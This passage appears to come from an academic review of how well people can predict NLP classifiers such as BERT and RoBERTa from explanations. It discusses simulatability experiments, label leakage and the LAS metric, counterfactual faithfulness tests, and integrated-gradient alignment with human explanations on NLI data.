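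Another reason to doubt the prototype result is that no group made both attempts without explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone, but people were also attempting the same items for a second time. This hardly matters in the forward test, where the average change across the five methods was only +0.2 points. In the counterfactual test, predictions improved with all five methods, by 6.1 points on average. Perhaps every kind of explanation helped a little, or perhaps people did better because it was their second attempt. Prototypes improved predictions by 4.3 points more than the other four methods did on average, with a margin of error of about ten points.

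In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model to make the predictions in place of a person. They report that the results corroborated Hase and Bansal's findings about which explanations are useful. But the model received each test item with its explanation, which the human participants never had in the forward test. The results therefore show what information an explanation contains, but don't show whether a person can remember it and apply it to something new.

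### More people, and more access to the model

Memory may have been part of the difficulty, since some participants told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, reduced this problem by giving people one test item after every two training items. They also let participants edit the text and see how the model's output changed.

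Arora and colleagues asked 173 participants to predict whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake. For BERT, people who saw LIME highlights during training were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for people who saw no explanations. After adjusting for which reviews people saw, they estimated LIME's effect at zero, with an interval from −5.5 to +5.4 points. This is much stronger evidence against a large benefit than the film-review result, although the task is very hard for people, who can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time.

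One kind of explanation made participants better at changing BERT's answers. The researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT and listed the twenty words it associated most strongly with each label. They also highlighted influential words in each review. In later tests without this help, these participants could edit 31.6% of reviews so that BERT changed its answer, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations, but they predicted BERT's output no better than the others. Someone who knows some of the words that push a model towards "fake" can change its answer by adding more of them, but predicting its answer to an unedited review also requires weighing those words against everything else in the review.

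Inaccurate explanations could also have contributed to the poor results, since LIME only approximates a model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this uncertainty by simulating the classifier. They showed 200 people line charts with highlighted regions and varied how much of the highlighting fell on the region that determined the label. Participants predicted less accurately when the overlap was 70% or 55% than when it was complete. But even with completely correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. Making LIME more faithful to BERT might therefore help, but many people would still have trouble working out the rule.

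### Feeling able to predict

Asking people whether an explanation helps would be much easier than testing them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. LIME had the highest average rating on both kinds of data, including 4.78 on film reviews, even though it raised participants' accuracy there by only one point.

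Higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records. But these intervals don't rule out a useful relationship. At their upper ends, people would be roughly 15 points more accurate with an explanation they rated 7 than with one they rated 4.

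Rating how well an explanation shows a system's reasons differs somewhat from rating how predictable the system is. In his dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, Schuff (2024) suggested that earlier ratings may have failed to predict performance because they measured something too loosely related to it. He developed a questionnaire about predictability itself, and Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) present its current form in *Perceived System Predictability*. People rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and the score is the average of their ratings.

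Schuff and colleagues compared this feeling with actual performance by having 200 people predict a program that labels restaurant reviews. The program adds up a positive or negative score for each word, so it makes some recognisable mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." positive. Participants saw 20 examples, half of which the program had labelled wrongly, and then predicted its output for new sentences. Some saw the word scores as a heatmap or a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. For two groups, the researchers added random noise to the scores.

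The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and actually predicting it was 0.05, which is practically nothing. The two also responded to different things:

- People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts of the same numbers, but they were no more accurate.
- Noise made people less accurate, but they didn't feel any less able to predict.

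Schuff and colleagues suspect that people failed to notice the noise because they could rely on their own sense of whether a review was positive. In an earlier study with coloured shapes and arbitrary labels, participants had no such sense to rely on, and their ratings did vary with how predictable the system was. If this explanation is right, the risk is at least as great in NLI, where a participant who understands both sentences may feel sure of the model's answer without knowing anything about the model.

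The paper nevertheless concludes that perceived predictability predicts accuracy, based on a statistical model that allows for curved relationships and adjusts for several other measurements, including trust. In that model, people who found the program more predictable were moderately more accurate (p = .01), and people who trusted it more were less accurate. People who found it predictable also tended to trust it, so the two relationships could largely cancel out in the simple correlation. The questionnaire may therefore be informative alongside a measure of trust, but it can't replace a prediction test.

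Baer and colleagues also found that participants' self-ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlights were completely correct. Outside a laboratory, users rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when to rely on their sense that they understand it.

### Neighbours for images, and LIME against SHAP

None of these experiments tested nearest-neighbour examples, the main part of the System X explanations. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested them in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, using a program that decides whether a photograph is about baseball. They asked 149 people to predict the program's answers for three blocks of 20 images and told them the actual answer after each image. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the image's four nearest neighbours, measured by the features the program uses.

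| Average correct, of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| With neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped, and the difference in the last block is far too large to be chance. But the program was right on 14 images in every block, and participants could label the images almost perfectly, so anyone who assumed the program was always right would have scored about 14. The people without neighbours scored lower than that in every block, so trying to foresee the program's mistakes lowered their scores on balance. With neighbours, the average passed 14 only in the last block, by 0.3 of an image.

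People who saw neighbours were also slightly less confident than the others, despite being more accurate, so their sense of how well they were doing again did not match their performance.

The neighbours also lowered the accuracy of participants' own labelling, from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately picked many images whose neighbours belonged to the other category, and seeing several baseball pictures seems to have made some people more willing to see baseball in a picture of something else.

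*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP, which divides a model's output among the input features using a rule from game theory. The 46 participants, who had experience in machine learning or data science, predicted whether a model would put a home in a low, medium or high price class. In a trial run, people had relied on their knowledge of things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

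Each participant saw three explained examples, one for each class, and then predicted the model's output for two homes, both of which it had misclassified. After seeing more explanations, including some for homes that the model had misclassified, they predicted its output for the same two homes again.

| Correct predictions of the model's output | Before the extra examples | After |
|---|---|---|
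| LIME (24 people, 48 answers) | 20 (42%) | 31 (65%) |
| SHAP (22 people, 44 answers) | 15 (34%) | 23 (52%) |

The SHAP group started at about random guessing among three classes. Both groups improved, and Jalali and colleagues report that the LIME group scored significantly higher than the SHAP group after the extra examples (p = .029). That score also includes points for naming the home's true class and for suspecting an error. When they compared only the answers about the model's output, they found no significant difference (p = .203).

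They recommend that explanations include misclassified examples. This is sensible, since someone who sees only correct answers has little chance to learn how a model fails. But everyone saw explanations throughout and answered about the same two homes twice, so the improvement could come from the extra explanations, from seeing more of the model's answers or from having more time to think.

### From two labels to three

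Hase and Bansal's controls would all work for NLI, but balancing is harder. Three true labels and three possible outputs make nine kinds of item instead of four, and BERT outputs neutral so rarely on some templates that it is difficult to find enough items of every kind. If each kind makes up a ninth of the test, the model is right on a third of the items, so always predicting the true label scores 33%, the same as guessing. This would be true for both BERT and RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's higher accuracy could no longer explain a difference in how well people predict the two models.

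A third label also makes mistakes harder to predict. With film reviews, a participant who realises that the model will get a positive review wrong knows that it will output negative. With NLI, the participant still has to choose between two wrong labels. Someone who could always tell whether the model would make a mistake, but not which one, would score 100% on a balanced two-label test but only about 67% on a balanced three-label test.

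LIME's apparent success on income records is a poor guide to how well it would work on NLI. Every record has the same columns, so a participant who learns that a certain level of education pushes the output one way can use this on the next record. In ordinary prose, an important word in one example may never appear again. Template items are in between, because words such as "not" and "before" recur. But the effect of these words depends on how the two sentences relate to each other, which separate word weights can't show.

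The baseball result is more encouraging for neighbours, but people can compare five photographs at a glance, while five pairs of sentences take careful reading. Neighbours could also change people's own labels more with sentences than with photographs, because almost everyone agrees on whether a photograph shows baseball, but people often disagree about whether one sentence contradicts another. This is another reason to collect participants' own labels before showing them any neighbours.

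## When an explanation gives the answer away

Hase and Bansal kept explained items out of their forward test so that nobody could read the answer off LIME's display. A written explanation can give away a model's output just as completely without stating it. This problem, called *label leakage*, makes a model look easy to predict even if the observer has learned nothing that would help predict the next item.

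### A label in the form of a sentence

Suppose a model reads the premise "A man is singing" and the hypothesis "A person is singing", outputs entailment, and explains that "a man is a person". The explanation is true and relevant. But explanations of the form "an A is a B" usually accompany entailment, so anyone who has read many of them could guess the label without seeing the pair, even if the nouns were invented.

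| Explanation | Likely label |
|---|---|
| A blick is a dax. | Entailment |
| A blick is not a dax. | Contradiction |
| A blick does not have to be a dax. | Neutral |

Much of the research on this problem uses *e-SNLI* (2018). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues created it by asking crowdworkers to explain the labels in SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each worker saw a pair with its true label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation using some of them. For example, one premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis is that the adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

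To avoid formulaic answers, the researchers searched for templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched one. A network given only the explanation still predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test pairs. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, got 97.67% with a newer model, and adding the sentence pair raised this only to 98.72%. They suggest that the pair adds so little because the workers had been told to write explanations that made sense on their own.

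The form of an explanation doesn't always determine the label. As Camburu and colleagues point out, "A woman is a person" also explains why "There is no person in the park" contradicts "A woman is in the park". A reader going by form alone would wrongly guess entailment, but such cases are rare in the dataset, as the 96.83% figure shows.

### Adjusting for leakage

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed LAS, a measure of how much explanations help an observer. To avoid simply rewarding explanations for revealing the label, LAS separates those that leak it from those that don't and gives the two groups equal weight. The researchers don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation of an NLI label will usually reveal it.

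The simulator is usually T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, which they trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. During training they randomly hid either the sentence pair or the explanation, so that the simulator could also work with only one of them. The score then takes five steps:

1. The simulator predicts the output from the sentence pair alone. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if it is right on item *i* and 0 if it is wrong.
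2. It predicts the output from the explanation alone. If it is right, the explanation counts as leaking and *kᵢ* is 1. Otherwise *kᵢ* is 0.
3. It predicts the output from the pair and the explanation together. Let *bᵢ* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The explanation's effect on the item is *bᵢ* − *aᵢ*, which is 1 if it helped, −1 if it hurt and 0 if it made no difference.
5. The experimenter averages these effects within each group, then takes the average of the two results.

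If *n*₁ explanations leak and *n*₀ do not, the formula is

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}(b_i - a_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

In this invented example, 90 of 100 explanations leak.

| Explanations | Items | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 80 | 88 | +8.9 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10.0 points |
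| All | 100 | 86 | 93 | +7.0 points |

Without adjusting for leakage, the explanations give a gain of 7 points. The adjusted score is (8.9 − 10.0)/2, or about −0.6, which suggests that they did slightly more harm than good. But each non-leaking item counts nine times as much as a leaking one, so if the simulator had got one more of the ten non-leaking items right with the explanation, the score would have been 4.4.

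The test for leakage is also rough. A simulator that guesses among three equally common labels is right a third of the time, so about a third of empty explanations would count as leaking. An explanation that clearly points to the wrong label counts as non-leaking, just like one that points to no label.

### Scores on e-SNLI

Hase and colleagues used four arrangements to train T5 to label SNLI pairs and explain its answers. In some, T5 wrote the explanation for a particular label, and in others it based the explanation on the sentence pair alone. The table gives the scores with 95% confidence intervals.

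| Source of the explanations | LAS | Simulator's accuracy with pair and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% |
| One network labels and explains, without using its label to explain | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% |
| One network labels and explains, using its label to explain | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% |
| A separate network writes one explanation before the label is chosen | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% |
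| A separate network writes one explanation for each possible label | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% |

Hase and colleagues conclude that the two arrangements that use a label do about as well as people. The comparison is loose, because for the human explanations the simulator had to predict the label people gave, not a model's output. The score of 4.31 therefore doesn't show that human explanations help anyone predict a model.

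The researchers estimate that about 97% of the human explanations leak. The test set has 9,824 pairs, so roughly 295 non-leaking explanations determine half of the human score. The two label-based arrangements probably have even fewer non-leaking explanations. Their confidence intervals are more than twice as wide, and the researchers note that intervals widen when very few explanations are non-leaking.

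The most informative score in the table is −15.83, which Hase and colleagues attribute to non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator. A network that doesn't use its own label when it writes an explanation can support a different label. For example, it might output neutral and then write "a man is a person", which supports entailment. If the leaking explanations did no harm overall, the non-leaking ones must have lowered the simulator's accuracy by at least 31 points.

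### Checking the simulator against people

Researchers can score thousands of explanations by using a program as the simulator, but the results matter for human prediction only if people respond to explanations in a similar way. Hase and colleagues tested whether they do in two experiments.

In one test, three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 items drawn from SNLI and a set of commonsense questions. Together they gave 1,800 responses, three per item, with one based on the input alone, one on the explanation alone and one on both. No researcher saw the same item twice.

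On 468 of the 600 items (78%), the researchers and the program agreed about whether the explanation leaked the answer. They agreed about whether it helped, hurt or made no difference on only 351 (58.5%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.50 for the first judgment and 0.18 for the second. Of the 159 explanations that helped the program, only 50 helped the researchers. Most of the rest made no difference to the researchers, often because they could already predict the answer from the input.

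Hase and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the effect of the explanation, and treat the experiment as support for their simulator. The experiment supports using the simulator to detect leakage much more strongly than using it to measure how much an explanation helps. Even with leakage, the simulator makes errors where they matter most, in the group that is supposed to be free of it. It classified 214 explanations as non-leaking, but people could name the answer from 87 of them (41%).

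In the other experiment, crowdworkers rated explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers chose 200 items from each dataset, with five explanations per item, and kept 902 responses after removing careless raters. Ratings did not track the LAS scores of individual items. Among leaking explanations for SNLI, those that helped the simulator averaged 3.18, and those that made no difference averaged 3.25. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone. People seem to prefer explanations that give the answer away, which is another reason not to use ratings in place of a prediction test.

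### When almost everything leaks

Pruthi and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating Explanations* that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the average over non-leaking explanations then divides by zero. They add that the score will be high if all but one leak.

A single item can decide whether a whole set of explanations scores very well or very badly. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and they raise the number of correct predictions on those items from 89 to 99, a gain of 10.1 points. The score is then 55 if the last explanation helps, 5 if it makes no difference, and −45 if it hurts.

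The e-SNLI scores are not that fragile, but they still vary a lot. When Hase and colleagues retrained their models twice from different random starting points, the score for human explanations went from 4.31 to 1.68 and 5.34, and the score of −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66. Replacing the T5 simulator with the larger version of RoBERTa lowered the human score to −1.09 ± 2.69. The explanations and labels were the same, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the score depends on the simulator as well as on the explanations. Sorting the explanations into anywhere from 2 to 100 levels of leakage usually changed the scores by less than a point, so the instability is not just a result of having only two groups.

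Pruthi and colleagues also doubt that averaging the groups solves the original problem, and I think this is the more serious objection.

Explanations in the leaking group can still raise the final score by giving away the label. If they only state the label, and this raises the simulator's accuracy by 10 points, they add 5 points to the final score.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that, on a set of commonsense questions, sentences that only stated the answer had a higher LAS (0.506, where the maximum is 1) than real explanations written by people (0.365). The paper's method uses a small model to find the words that give the answer away, generates versions of the explanations with those words changed, and trains the simulator to ignore them. On yes-or-no questions, real explanations scored 0.115 by this method, or 0.119 with the answer added at the end, while the answer alone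 scored 0.038. The paper didn't test the method on NLI, where it might work less well because a word that gives away the label can also be essential to the explanation, like "not" in "a dog is not a cat".

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) argue in *FRAME* that an explanation that restates the label should get the highest score, because they want to measure how consistent an explanation is with the model's output, and nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself. This makes sense for checking consistency, but a restated label doesn't help someone predict the model's next answer. They also found that existing measures failed at least one of their three requirements on e-SNLI and two other datasets.

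### Testing the explanation's logic

In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by never showing the explanation to a simulator. They use the explanation to write a new hypothesis, work out which label that hypothesis must logically have, and check whether the model outputs that label.

| Original label | Original hypothesis | Explanation | New hypothesis | Required label |
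|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The dog is barking at the girl. | The dog is an animal. | The animal is barking at the girl. | Entailment |
| Contradiction | There is a cat running. | A dog is not a cat. | There is a dog running. | Entailment |
| Neutral | The skateboarders are waiting for their turn at a competition. | Looking on does not mean waiting for their turn. | The skateboarders are looking. | Entailment |
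| Neutral | The same | The same | The skateboarders are waiting for their turn. | Neutral |

A language model does the rewriting in two steps, guided by twenty worked examples for each label. It picks out the two things that the explanation relates, such as "dog" and "cat", and then substitutes one for the other in the hypothesis. The score is

$$\text{FTC} = 1 - d(\hat{p}, p),$$

where *p̂* is the model's output for the new hypothesis, *p* is the required label and *d* is the distance between them. In the simplest version, *d* is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Other versions use the model's probabilities. An explanation that only says "the answer is contradiction" gains nothing here, because it contains no pair of terms to swap.

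To test the score, Sia and colleagues replaced the written premises with the photographs they describe, so that a new hypothesis couldn't match its premise just by sharing words with it. The model under study therefore worked with pictures, unlike BERT and RoBERTa. People wrote new hypotheses from human explanations, and annotators labelled these hypotheses. A good score should be higher on items where the model agrees with the annotators than on items where it disagrees. In the table, 1 means a score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The FTC figures are for one of the versions that use probabilities.

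| Original label (required label) | Items excluded | LAS | FTC | LAS, all items | FTC, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (entailment) | 46.6% | 0.585 | 0.743 | 0.570 | 0.448 |
| Entailment (entailment) | 13.3% | 0.481 | 0.747 | 0.483 | 0.579 |
| Neutral (entailment) | 24.4% | 0.436 | 0.631 | 0.491 | 0.437 |
| Neutral (neutral) | 28.6% | 0.410 | 0.644 | 0.449 | 0.645 |

FTC beats LAS in every row of the main results, although Sia and colleagues acknowledge that the test resembles the way they calculate FTC. But those results exclude every item on which the annotators' label differed from the logically required one. With all items included, FTC does worse than both LAS and chance in two of the four rows.

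Sia and colleagues attribute these mismatches to poor explanations. Some of the explanations are poor, but one example suggests a problem with the method. The original hypothesis is that a dog is sitting on a porch, and the explanation is that a dog cannot run and sit at the same time. Under the method, the new hypothesis, that a dog is running on a porch, should be an entailment, but the annotators still chose contradiction. If the picture shows a dog running somewhere else, the explanation is correct but leaves out the porch. The method depends on the explanation giving a sufficient reason for the label, but Camburu and colleagues accepted explanations of contradictions that mentioned only one of several reasons.

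A model that labels nearly everything correctly can also pass the test for the wrong reason, because it will output the required label for almost any true explanation, whether or not that explanation describes how the model works. The same confusion between accuracy and predictability affects the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa. The method is also hard to use outside NLI because most written explanations are too complex to translate into logic, as Jiang and colleagues note.

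### Explaining other items

A simpler safeguard is to explain some items and test people on others. Pruthi and colleagues built their measure on this idea. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples with highlighted words, then predicts the teacher's output for new examples without highlights.

They tested the safeguard with highlights that gave away the teacher's answer. They highlighted the opening words of film reviews that the teacher labeled positive, and the words just after the opening in reviews it labeled negative. A student that saw these highlights on the test reviews could work out every answer from their position. When the highlights were withheld at test time, a BERT student trained with them on 1,000 reviews matched the teacher on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without highlights.

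Pruthi and colleagues also tried the design on 30 crowdworkers. Each studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the model's output for 20 reviews without them. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the model was wrong on half of the reviews. People who had seen LIME highlights were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for highlights based on the network's attention weights and 75% for words highlighted at random. None of the differences was statistically significant. There was no sign that the highlights helped once they could no longer give away the answer, though groups of ten are too small to rule out a benefit.

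*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* takes a similar precaution with question answering by explaining the answer to one question and asking for a prediction about another.

The System X experiment had this protection too, because it highlighted words in the neighbours and not in the test item. If it had highlighted "not" in the test hypothesis "Margaret is not from Russia", a participant might have guessed contradiction from the highlight alone. Highlights on a neighbour could reveal only the model's answer to that neighbour, which was already on the screen. To use them to predict the model's answer to the test item, participants had to decide whether the same words would matter there.

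The choice of neighbours can still leak the answer, because it depends on the same vector that the model uses to compute the test item's label. Choosing neighbours with a different model's representations would reduce this leakage, but the model under study may not treat those examples as similar.

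## Whether models attend to the words people expect

Someone who tries to trick a model usually has a theory about which words will mislead it. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) compared these theories with the words that actually affected the models' outputs. BERT matched people's expectations better than RoBERTa did, which seems to conflict with the System X experiment, where people found RoBERTa easier to predict.

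### Accounts from people who fooled a model

The theories come from the ANLI dataset. To build it, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave crowdworkers a passage and a label, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. After each attempt, the workers saw the probability the model gave to each label. When they fooled the model, they wrote down why their label was right and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

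One passage mentioned the assassination of a Mexican journalist. The worker's hypothesis was that another person "laid waste to" him, and the model output neutral instead of entailment. The worker suspected that the model didn't recognise the phrase "laid waste". Some workers justified the correct label without suggesting why the model got it wrong. For a false hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, the worker wrote only that they are good for hand-to-hand combat and not ranged.

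### Integrated gradients

To find out which words moved a model, Prasad and colleagues used *integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). LIME deletes words and watches the output, but integrated gradients needs access to the network itself. It starts from an empty input, in which zeros replace the numbers that represent each word, and moves in small steps towards the real input. At each step, it measures how much the output would respond to a slight change in each number. Adding up these responses along the way gives the score:

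$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here *F* is the model's output for one label, *x* is the real input, *x*′ is the empty input, and α goes from 0 to 1 as the input changes from *x*′ to *x*. The scores for all the words add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real and empty inputs.

Prasad and colleagues calculated the scores for the true label and ignored their signs, so a word counts as important whether it pushed the model towards that label or away from it. They did this because the workers' explanations mix reasons why the label is right with reasons why the model was wrong.

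### Turning accounts into word scores

The accounts are ordinary prose, so the researchers also needed a score for how important each worker expected each word to be. They tried three methods:

- **Word overlap.** A word in the item scores 1 if it also occurs in the account and 0 if it doesn't. Very common words such as "the" always score 0.
- **A trained model.** A second model reads the item together with an account. It learns to output the true label and to say whether the account belongs to that item. Its integrated gradients then supply the scores.
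- **Expert marks.** Three of the researchers read the account and marked the words that they believed its writer had considered important. A word's score is the share of the three who marked it.

Marking by hand was slow, so the researchers marked only 60 items. They drew these at random from the items that all the models got wrong, 20 from each of ANLI's three rounds.

For each item, they calculated the correlation *r* between the expected scores and the model's actual scores. They then repeated the calculation with an account that somebody had written for a different item, chosen at random, and subtracted the result. This removes any match that arises because, for example, a model always gives high scores to words in certain positions. Over *n* items, the measure is

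$$\Delta A = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\operatorname{arctanh}(r_i) - \operatorname{arctanh}(r_i^{\text{random}})\bigr]\right).$$

The arctanh function puts correlations on a scale where averaging them makes more sense, and tanh converts the result back. If the correlation is 0.50 with the real account and 0.15 with the random one, the alignment is 0.38, close to the 0.35 that simple subtraction would give.

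A model that largely ignored the passage could still match a worker's account much better than it matches a random account about something else. Workers' accounts tend to discuss the hypothesis, which is much shorter than the passage, and such a model would give its highest scores to words in the hypothesis. A close match therefore doesn't show that the model connected the two texts in the way the worker had in mind.

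### Results for eight models

Prasad and colleagues trained each model five times on a combination of NLI datasets that included ANLI. Six of the models were *transformers*, the type of network that includes BERT and RoBERTa. The other two were a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The table shows the models' accuracy on ANLI and their alignment on the 60 items.

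| Model | Accuracy | Word overlap | Trained model | Expert marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 48.0% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| BERT, larger | 49.2% | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 50.5% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 55.4% | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA, smaller | 52.3% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| ELECTRA, larger | 58.1% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Recurrent network | 40.0% | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
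| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The smaller BERT has the highest alignment in all three columns, and each smaller transformer scores higher than its larger version. The effect of size was statistically significant for all three measures. But the bag-of-words model scores close to zero with every method, so being small isn't enough for high alignment.

The two automatic methods are poor substitutes for reading the accounts. Across words, the rank correlation with the expert marks was only 0.24 for word overlap and 0.14 for the trained model. The expert marks are also imperfect, because they record three researchers' beliefs about what someone else believed. Reassuringly, all three methods give similar estimates of size.

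More accurate models did not reliably match people's expectations better. By the expert measure, alignment with those expectations had a correlation of 0.42 with accuracy on ANLI, but this was entirely due to the bag-of-words model, which scored low on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04. Alignment also had no significant correlation with accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' test of whether models rely on shortcuts such as word overlap.

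The correlation of −0.04 may understate how closely accuracy and alignment are related across models. The researchers calculated it from a separate point for each training run and each round of ANLI, and the rounds vary a lot in difficulty. Using the table's averages for the six transformers, the correlation is −0.83, so the more accurate models tended to match people's expectations less well. Six models are too few to tell whether accuracy itself plays a role, because the larger versions are also more accurate.

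### Why RoBERTa can still be easier to predict

Tarunesh and colleagues compared BERT with the larger RoBERTa. By the expert measure, BERT had an alignment of 0.39 and RoBERTa 0.21, but people predicted RoBERTa's answers better.

The results are compatible because they concern different items and different questions. Prasad and colleagues looked only at errors, whereas participants in the System X experiment predicted a mixture of right and wrong answers. Someone who understands the sentences can predict many of the right answers without knowing which words the model relied on.

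| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items the model gets right | 50% | 65% |
| Share of its right answers that people predict | 90% | 90% |
| Share of its errors that people predict | 20% | 10% |
| Share of all its answers that people predict | 55% | 62% |

People are twice as good at predicting BERT's errors, but they predict RoBERTa better overall because it makes fewer of them.

Even when a model errs, knowing which words it relies on isn't enough to predict its answer. Suppose two models both rely heavily on "not" in the hypothesis "Margaret is not from Russia", as people would expect. If the word pushes one model towards entailment and the other towards contradiction, their answers would differ, but their alignment could be identical because the measure ignores the direction of a word's effect. Conversely, people may be able to predict consistent errors, such as RoBERTa's on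 the birth-year items, even if the model relies on words that nobody would expect.

The models also had different training, and the test items ranged from long passages in ANLI to short template sentences in the System X experiment. Tarunesh and colleagues could make the comparison much fairer by scoring their participants only on the items that each model got wrong. If people also predicted RoBERTa's errors better than BERT's, RoBERTa's greater accuracy could not explain why they predict it better.

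### Whose expectations, and of which model

The workers who wrote the accounts had been trying to fool a larger BERT in the first round of ANLI and a group of RoBERTa models in the other two, not these eight models. Prasad and colleagues trained their own versions, partly on ANLI, so the training data for even their larger BERT included examples that fooled the original. Nobody wrote an account of the smaller BERT, which matched the accounts best. The scores therefore measure how well each model fits what people expect of NLI models in general, not whether people understood that particular model.

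Studying only errors also does not show whether the models rely on the expected words when they are right. The researchers had only errors to study because workers wrote accounts only when they had fooled the model. The researchers suggest collecting accounts of correct answers too, and keeping the reasons for the label separate from the reasons for the error.

Models look more humanlike on ordinary items. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) had three annotators link phrases across the two texts in 3,865 SNLI items and 3,206 items from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking", an annotator would link "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking", and mark both pairs as opposites. The researchers then removed linked phrases and recorded how much the model's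 confidence in its answer fell.

For the shortest phrases, removing the links that mattered for the label lowered the models' confidence more per word removed than removing random pairs of phrases did. The effect was stronger for links that all three annotators had marked. On SNLI, the six versions of BERT and RoBERTa did not differ significantly and showed no sign of the gap between smaller and larger models.

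But these annotators knew the true label and were justifying it, not guessing how a model would behave. Their instructions required at least one pair of opposites for every contradiction. The evidence is weaker for entailment. On SNLI entailments, removing one phrase from a link and a random phrase from the other sentence lowered confidence more than removing both linked phrases. The models may have depended on individual phrases, and the link between them may have added little.

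### What highlighted words leave out

The label in NLI depends on how two sentences relate, so the links between phrases matter. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, argue that highlighting single words will therefore fail to explain a model's predictions on this task, although it may work for models that judge whether a review is positive. In one of their examples, the premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". Highlighting words in these sentences can't show whether the model identified who encouraged whom.

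A small example shows what gets lost. Suppose an input has two words, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 when the words are present and 0 when absent. One model outputs *x*₁*x*₂, which is 1 only when both words are present. Another outputs (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, so each word adds 1/2 regardless of the other.

| | Needs both words | Counts each word |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients score of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
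| Output after deleting one word | 0 | 0.5 |

In the model that needs both words, the response to either word rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input is filled in, averaging 0.5. In the other model, the response stays at 0.5. The highlights are identical, so a person can't use them to tell which model will still give a fairly high output when one word is missing. LIME would also give the words the same weights in both models if it counted all four combinations of words equally.

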